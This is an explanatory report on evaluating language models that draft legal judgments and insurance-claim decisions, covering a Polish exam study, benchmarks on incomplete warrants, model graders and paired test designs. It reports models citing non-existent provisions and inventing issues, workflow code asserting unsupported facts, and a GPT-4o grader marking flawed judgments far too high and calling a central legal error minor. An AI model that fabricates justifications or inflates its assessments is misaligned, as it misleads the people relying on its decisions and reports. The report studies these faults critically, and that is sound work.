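The workflow used the research question to search for similar cases. The provisions field held the articles the appellant had cited, which are not always the ones that govern the dispute. If the appellant overlooks the decisive article, a model that keeps strictly to this record can't use it. A rule list drawn from the law itself would avoid this problem.

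The model then marked each decidable allegation as upheld, dismissed or partially upheld, and gave reasons linking the recorded facts to the provisions. It could also add references to case law. The workflow combined the results into a judgment, with the orders before the justification.

### Missing facts in the two halves

If a crucial fact was missing, the model was supposed to mark the allegation "undecidable". Karp and colleagues introduced this label because the Chamber dismisses unfounded allegations, but would normally ask for more information or evidence when it has too little to decide.

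The label also covered contradictory facts, which is harder to defend. Parties to a dispute often contradict each other, so a workflow that marked every contradicted allegation as undecidable would leave much of the adjudicator's work undone. The study doesn't report how often the models used the label or whether they did so correctly.

The formal half treated gaps very differently. For the start of the appeal period, the model was instructed that the date "cannot be empty" and that it should "always" enter one. This field also combined a fact with a rule, since the model had to find a date in the file and decide whether the law counts the appeal period from it. If the file had no such date, the model could not fill in the field honestly.

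The workflow assumed that the appellant had met any requirement the case description did not mention, such as a power of attorney. That is sensible in an exam, where the description usually includes whatever matters, but it would often be wrong in real appeals. According to Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza, 830 of the appeals filed in 2025, or about 14%, had formal defects that the appellant had to correct.

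The workflow went further when the description showed that a requirement had not been met. Unless the description clearly stated that the defect remained, the judgment would say that the Chamber had asked the appellant to correct it and that the appellant had done so in time, even if nothing in the file supported this. That is an invented fact, even though it came from ordinary code rather than a model. In practice, the Chamber returned 286 appeals in 2025, about 5% of those it dealt with, because appellants had failed to pay the fee or correct other defects. A separate value, "assumed met", would at least have let readers see which statements had no source.

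### High scores on the formal fields

Karp and colleagues tested the formal half on 101 cases whose details a researcher had checked by hand. GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 97.3% on the yes-or-no fields, compared with 96.2% for Claude and 94.2% for Bielik. Average accuracy on the dates, amounts and counts was 98.1%, 97.5% and 96.4%, respectively.

These scores show that the models could usually find facts in the text. They show much less about unusual cases, because nearly all the appeals were in order. Only about four appeals (4%) were late, so a program that called every appeal timely would be right 96% of the time. On whether other contractors had been told about the appeal, Claude's F1 of 95.8% and accuracy of 92.1% imply that the right answer was "yes" in at least nine cases out of ten. Always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of about 95% or more. With so few exceptions, the test can't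 reveal much harm from assuming that requirements are met.

GPT-4.1 did worst on the field for whether there were clear grounds for ending a case without a full judgment, with an F1 of 89.8%. Bielik, the smallest model, scored 95.2% on that field.

### The committee's marks

None of the models passed the written part. The table shows the committee's marks beside those of GPT-4o, which Karp and colleagues used as a model grader:

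| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of reasoning (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
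| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The low marks for facts are compatible with the high scores on the formal fields because the exam's criterion for facts also covers how the candidate weighs the evidence and resolves the case. The committee found that GPT-4.1 and Claude stated the facts mostly accurately, though Claude had largely copied them from the case description.

The scores of zero for legal provisions are more relevant to fabricated justifications. Claude misapplied several provisions and cited some that don't exist. The errors the committee found across the judgments included a citation to Article 514(4), which is not in the procurement law. Bielik repeated provisions from the case description without interpreting them. GPT-4.1 did the same and added excerpts from past rulings that had little to do with the dispute.

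The committee said that GPT-4.1 also "invented a problem not present in the case". The model confused the content of the company's bid with the documents supporting it. This distinction was central because, according to the official answers, the incomplete document had no bearing on how the public body should evaluate the bid.

In another example of a sound decision poorly justified, the committee considered the resolution in Claude's judgment formally correct but the reasoning for it inconsistent and flawed. GPT-4.1's resolution was flawed, but it scored seven points more than Claude overall, mainly because its judgment was better constructed. Counting only correct outcomes would have ranked Claude higher.

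Karp and colleagues report that all three judgments wrongly named a panel of three members when the case called for one. (Their summary of the committee's comments on Claude describes the opposite mistake.) Three is the general rule for contracts at or above the EU thresholds, but the Chamber's president can assign a single member instead. This exception is now the usual practice. About 64% of the appeals filed in 2025 concerned contracts above the thresholds, while three-member panels heard only 13% of appeals. The workflow's list of formal fields had no entry for panel size, so the case record contained nothing to correct the general rule.

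The committee knew that models had written the judgments, which may have lowered the marks. Human candidates' papers carry only a code number until marking is finished, but the researchers could not arrange a blind comparison because the law restricts disclosure of the exam questions. The committee members said the judgments were so unlike those of human candidates that knowing a model had written them made no difference. The models were also tested on only one exam case, so the marks can't be used to rank them reliably.

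### A grader that saw the error and gave 28 out of 30

GPT-4o had a marking scheme based on the official criteria and a list of 12 correct answers, including the role of Article 107(2), but it still gave every judgment at least 85 points. Its mark exceeded the committee's by the most for the worst judgment, Bielik's, where the gap was 77 points, compared with 60 for Claude's and 51 for GPT-4.1's.

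In its comments on Bielik, GPT-4o did note that the judgment relied on Article 107(3), about not supplementing documents, when it should have considered Article 107(2). The error is central to the case because, under Article 107(2), the public body should have asked the company for the missing material. But GPT-4o called it a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points out of 30. GPT-4o could use the answer list to recognise the error, but not to judge how serious it was.

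Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. GPT-4o's prompt defined "flow of reasoning" as the precision, clarity and enforceability of the orders, so the scores under that criterion are not strictly comparable. But GPT-4o differed most from the committee on whether the judgment selected, interpreted and applied the law correctly, which the prompt did cover. Zhou and colleagues' model grader agreed with legal experts much more closely, but it checked for specified kinds of error. GPT-4o had to reduce a whole judgment to a few marks, and it gave all three judgments the same mark for the legal provisions.

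Good style probably made the faults harder to notice. The committee members first thought the judgments looked legally correct, and changed their minds only when they read more closely.

### Whether the restriction reduced hallucinated reasoning

Karp and colleagues state that forcing the justification to "operate only on explicitly extracted provisions and facts" reduced the risk of hallucinated reasoning. However, they report no run without that restriction. All three models wrote their exam judgments with the same workflow, and the study includes no results for written judgments from the earlier trials on past exam cases. The statement is therefore a reason for choosing the design, and the size of any reduction is unknown.

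The judgments also cast doubt on how well the restriction worked. The non-existent Article 514(4) can't have come from an accurate list of the provisions in an appeal, so either an earlier step put it into the record or the model that wrote the reasons went beyond the record. The study doesn't trace the error to a step. It also describes no check that looked up each cited article in the law, which would have caught the error either way.

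Because the model was allowed to add case law, its reasons could also include irrelevant rulings that were not among the extracted facts and provisions. Karp and colleagues attribute many of the bad citations to their search, which matched wording without considering a provision's purpose or its place in the statute, so it could return a similarly worded provision from a different law.

The researchers saw frequent citation errors but no widespread invention of facts. There may have been little invention of facts to prevent, because the exam supplied the facts in one clear description and the models largely copied them. The restriction therefore may not have worked better for facts than for rules.

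## Testing whether staging reduced fabricated justifications

To measure what staging achieves, an insurer would need to compare staged and single-step answers to the same claims, which the Polish study did not do. Counting correct verdicts would not be enough, because the letter that wrongly describes the cellar claim as late still contains the correct verdict.

Zhao and colleagues built RGDT-Bench to measure how often correct verdicts come with inadequate reasons. Its tasks are answering questions about policies, judging statements about contracts, applying administrative regulations, and checking whether basketball transactions follow the rules. Six open models answered each of 904 prompts 16 times, and the researchers assessed the chain of thought as well as the final answer.

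For every prompt, a hidden reference lists the judgements that a full justification must contain, with the rules and evidence for each. An answer has a complete warrant if it passes five checks. The letter that rejects the cellar claim as late would pass only the last:

| Check | What the answer must do | The lateness letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Base each judgement on the rules that govern it | Applies the 30-day limit without the hospital exception |
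| Conditions | State every required judgement correctly | Calls the claim late |
| Evidence | Support each judgement with the case facts | Ignores the hospital letter |
| Aggregation | Combine all the required conditions correctly | Leaves out the groundwater exclusion |
| Outcome | Reach the right verdict | Correctly refuses payment |

GPT-5.6 Sol listed the claims in each chain of thought without seeing the reference, and code then compared those claims with the reference. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 of the answers, and their majority view matched the automatic label for 87%.

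### Correct verdicts with incomplete reasons

On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete warrants:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Incomplete warrants among correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% |

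More accurate models generally gave more complete reasons, but the two measures didn't always improve by similar amounts. The larger Qwen model's share of correct verdicts was 3.9 points higher than the smaller one's, while its share of incomplete warrants was only 0.6 points lower.

Among the correct answers with incomplete warrants, 44.5% failed the check on rule use, 41.6% on aggregation, 33.9% on evidence and 32.3% on conditions. These figures overlap because 35.9% of the answers failed more than one check. Nearly a third failed only on rule use, meaning their judgements of the conditions were correct but were not all based on the required rule. Answers with wrong or missing judgements usually failed another check too.

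An incomplete warrant may contain no fabrication. A letter that rejects the cellar claim because of groundwater, without mentioning the deadline, contains nothing false and gives a sufficient reason. Zhao and colleagues would still count its warrant as incomplete if the reference required a judgement on both conditions. For some of the basketball answers, they also recorded whether the answer used rules outside the reference set, but this did not affect completeness. An answer with a complete warrant may therefore also rely on an irrelevant rule, so the rate of fabrication could be higher than 40.2%.

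The benchmark also did not compare staged with single-step answers. Its closest test changed the instructions for a single response to ask for every condition, rule, piece of evidence and combining step. The share of incomplete warrants then fell by an average of 2.0 points for answers in prose and 1.3 points for answers in structured fields. This suggests that headings alone achieve little, but the test did not cover separate calls or a checked case record.

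### Why a model grader may miss the fault

Zhao and colleagues also tested 18 existing evaluators, mostly language models acting as judges. They used AUROC (called AUC in the probing experiments) to measure how well each evaluator told complete warrants from incomplete ones. Among correct answers, the best evaluator reached 57.26%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 70.54% when the set included wrong answers, but only 55.99% when every verdict was correct. Much of its apparent skill at judging reasons therefore came from spotting wrong verdicts.

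The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the completeness labels. It scored 69.24%, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained only to recognise correct verdicts. The model trained on completeness labels is still too weak to grade alone, because at the researchers' chosen threshold it caught 33.6% of the incomplete warrants among correct answers and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the complete ones.

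Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, found a related weakness when they had seven models choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error. On items that at least one model had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 89.7% of the time, but only 59.2% of the time when the error was an omitted qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall (80.5%) but more accurate on omissions (70.5%).

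A model grader with a high overall score could therefore miss the absent hospital exception. Before using one, an insurer should test it on letters with planted faults of every kind, including missing exceptions. People should also check a random sample of the letters the grader passes, because checking only those it flags would never reveal the faulty letters it passes. GPT-4o's marks in the Polish exam show how misleading an unchecked model grader can be.

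### Existing comparisons of fabrication rates

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly compared how often models fabricate justifications in staged and single-step answers when applying written rules to a case, though a few studies come close.

An older paper, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), did compare rates of invented facts, though on science questions with a supplied set of statements. In the staged version, one model selected relevant statements and another drew an inference from them without seeing the question. These two steps repeated until the system had enough to answer. The comparison model wrote its proof and answer together. It made up facts in 10% of the problems, and in 60% when the supplied text also contained distracting statements. The staged version made up facts in 1% of the problems without the distracting statements and 0% with them.

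The design nearly guarantees this result, because the selection step has to choose from the supplied statements. The result supports making a model copy its facts from a source, as in the extraction step, but the models tested had 7 billion parameters and were specially trained for the task. Another method, EntailmentWriter, made up facts in only 3% and 0% of the problems. On a separate set of logic problems, however, its last inference often did not follow from the statements it had selected, a fault that counting only invented facts would not reveal.

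*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) compared single-step answers with a method that extracts facts from a prompt and then writes from them. A GPT-5 model wrote and judged the answers. It rated the staged answer better in only 34 of 100 runs, although a revised version was rated better in 8 of 10. All 100 runs used the same prompt, so they show how the output varied on one task. The judge gave an overall preference and did not count invented facts.

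*Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) reports hallucination rates for a multi-stage method. But the method drafts an answer and then checks its claims, so the results can't show what happens when a model has to establish the facts before reaching a verdict.

### Setting up a fair comparison

An insurer can run its own test by giving the same claims to both versions. Some claims should resemble the cellar case, where a correct verdict is easy to defend with a false reason. Both versions should use the same model, claims file and policy text.

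Supplying the rules can reduce false citations without any staging. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models write essays in answer to 21 exam questions. A law graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent. Adding the relevant statutes to a prompt that already had worked examples lowered the share of false mentions from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, and only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. If only the staged arm received the policy, the insurer might credit staging with an improvement that came from supplying the policy. The statutes did much less to improve the use of facts, which experts criticised in 10 of the 32 essays they commented on that were written without the statutes and 10 of the 36 written with them.

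The arms should also have the same limit on computation. A workflow with three calls may do better only because the model has more room to reason. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a sequence of agents, giving both the same limit on reasoning tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 100 tokens, the sequence correctly answered 46.2% of questions that require several facts, and the single agent 33.3%. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%.

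Matching budgets is difficult. At the 100-token limit, the sequence still produced about 527 words of visible text, compared with 138 for the single agent. The study also found the provider's token counts unreliable, so it matched requested budgets instead. An insurer could likewise give the single-step arm the same token limit as all the staged calls combined, then report the cost and time of each arm.

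Graders should not know which arm produced an answer. A table of facts with page numbers would identify the staged arm, so a program should turn both outputs into letters with the same layout, without changing their reasons. Asking the graders afterwards to guess the arm would show whether this worked. They also need the full claims file and policy, because they can't tell from a letter alone that it leaves out a hospital stay.

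Even experts need practice before they can apply the definitions consistently. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied passages that software had selected to explain predictions about human rights cases. Before the main grading, four legal experts worked through twelve pilot cases in four rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines. One revision defined more precisely when a reason "supports" a conclusion. An insurer's graders would also have to agree beforehand whether a letter that omits a satisfied condition is faulty or merely brief.

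The graders should record invented facts, invented or misused rules, and conclusions that don't follow as separate faults. A combined total can hide a change. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with the same tools under three agent procedures:

| Procedure | Runs with any error | Runs with an error in planning, reasoning, memory or tool use |
|---|---|---|
| LawThinker | 90.9% | 46.2% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 92.0% | 66.6% |
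| ReAct | 90.9% | 60.1% |

Nearly every run contained some error, so the middle column hardly varies, while the last column differs by up to 20 points. This isn't a test of staging, because none of the procedures was a single-step answer, but such a test could have the same problem.

The comparison also depends on what is counted. In the essays that Choi and colleagues studied, adding worked examples without the statutes led Claude 3 Opus to mention laws and precedents 301 times instead of 144. False mentions rose from 21 to 53, but the error rate rose only from 14.6% to 17.6%. A staged letter may likewise list more facts than a single-step letter and so have more chances to get one wrong. For each kind of fault, the number of letters with at least one is a figure that an insurer can act on, and the number of faults per letter can accompany it.

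The insurer should count abstentions separately, because a workflow could lower its fault rate by returning "undecidable" for every difficult claim. It should report how often each arm did this and whether the file really lacked the necessary information. If an answer abstains because "no hospital letter was provided" when the letter is in the file, the stated reason is fabricated. The insurer should also count wrong verdicts separately, since staging may improve the reasons but make the verdicts worse.

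### Changing an entry in the case record

Graders can check whether a letter's reasons are correct, but they can't see whether those reasons produced the verdict. One test is to change a single entry in the case record, rerun the concluding step, and check whether the verdict and reasons change as the rules require. Truncation and corruption tests interfere with free-form reasoning in a similar way, but here testers can use the policy to work out the correct result of each change in advance.

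For the cellar claim, the tester changes the date on which the owner left hospital. The other dates stay the same, so 44 days still elapse between the damage and the claim:

| Discharge date in the record | Hospital days | Days that count | Result if groundwater caused the damage | Result if a pipe burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April (true date) | 40 | 4 | Reject: groundwater | Pay |
| 5 April | 35 | 9 | Reject: groundwater | Pay |
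| 15 March | 14 | 30 | Reject: groundwater | Pay |
| 14 March | 13 | 31 | Reject: groundwater and lateness | Reject: lateness |
| 10 March | 9 | 35 | Reject: groundwater and lateness | Reject: lateness |

In the groundwater case, the verdict should never change, so only the model's reasons can show whether it used the date. The burst-pipe version also tests the verdict. Changing the date to 5 April is a control, because a model that applies the rules should keep the same verdict and grounds. The March dates on either side of the limit test whether the model does the calculation or just reacts to an earlier date.

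A model's output can vary even when its input doesn't, so the tester should also run the original record several times. The effect of the date is then a difference:

Effect = P(letter cites lateness | 10 March) − P(letter cites lateness | 10 April)

A model that always applied the rules would score 1. Suppose another model cites lateness in 90 of 100 letters after the change and in 15 of 100 before it. Its score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. It missed a valid ground in 10 of the letters written after the change, and it gave a ground that the true record rules out in 15 of those written before it.

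If the concluding step still has access to the file, it may reasonably rely on the hospital letter rather than the changed record. The tester should therefore either remove that access or make the same change in the file. Changing the file also allows a comparison between the arms, because a single-step answer has no case record to edit. In the staged arm, it also tests whether the extraction step extracts the new date.

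Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a version of this test on twelve open models. In one task, the models filled in a true-or-false checklist for a chemistry answer and then gave a mark. The researchers edited the checklist and asked for the mark again. Instead of a checklist, the other tasks used answers to fact-checking questions, queries about a table, and step-by-step records of a computer program. In each task, a fixed calculation determined which result should follow from the edit.

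The researchers measured how often a model's result matched its own record and how often it matched both that record and the edited one. On average, the second rate was around 20 points lower on three tasks and 7 points lower on the fourth. For the program records, Qwen3-235B's rates were 74% and 16%. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without the record. When the edit had introduced an error, ignoring the edited record would have given the right output.

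Models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, which is more worrying for insurers. If a clerk corrects the discharge date, the model may keep the verdict it based on the wrong date. The corrected cases were ones the model had already got wrong, so they may have been harder. Stronger instructions to trust the record gave mixed results. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest wording raised the stricter score from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

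When the models passed the record to code that calculated the result, the drop was mostly under 3 points. This further supports letting code combine the conditions. The experiment used open models with their reasoning modes off, so current commercial models may behave differently.

If code draws the conclusion, changing a date in the record will always have the correct effect, so the test is more useful for the steps that still involve a model, such as reading the hospital letter or judging whether the engineer described groundwater.

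A model can pass the test and still give incorrect reasons. In the human rights study, the selected passages scored well on measures of how strongly they influenced the prediction, but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave. A claims model could likewise respond to every change in the hospital dates and still misinterpret the exception.

### A worked comparison of 400 claims

Suppose an insurer gives 400 claims to both arms. The graders find at least one fault in 80 single-step answers (20%) and 52 staged answers (13%). Because both arms received the same claims, the results can be paired:

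| | Staged answer faulty | Staged answer sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step answer faulty | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Single-step answer sound | 22 | 298 | 320 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

The 30 claims with two faulty answers and the 298 with two sound ones don't favour either arm. The comparison depends on the other 72, where only one answer was faulty. If the arms were equally prone to faults, about 36 of these claims would fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split of 50 to 22 is from an even one:

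(50 − 22)² / (50 + 22) = 784 / 72 ≈ 10.9

If there were no real difference, a value this large would occur by chance in about one in 1,000 comparisons. The fault rate fell by 7 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 11 points. This is good evidence that the staged arm produced fewer faulty answers on claims like these, but the benefit could be much smaller or larger than 7 points.

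The result doesn't show why the fault rate fell. If the staged arm also had a larger budget or a better prompt, either could be responsible. A third arm that used the same instructions and headings but produced a single response would help isolate the effect of separate steps. The total also doesn't show which faults became rarer. Invented facts could have fallen sharply while misused rules increased, so the insurer should repeat the paired comparison for each fault. Because this means running three tests, it should use a stricter significance level for each, such as 1.7% instead of 5%.

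The 22 claims where only the staged answer was faulty are worth reading closely because they may share a cause that the insurer can fix, such as a question that leads the model to overlook undated hospital stays. The seriousness of the faults also matters, because McNemar's test gives a misspelt clause number the same weight as an invented discharge date if the graders count both.

These figures also don't show whether the staged reasons are faithful, so the insurer needs the record-change test too.

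A small trial could easily miss a benefit of this size. With 100 claims in the same proportions, McNemar's statistic would be about 2.7, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The insurer would need about 290 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to be separate, because ten reworded versions of one claim for a flooded cellar would mostly show how the model handles that case.
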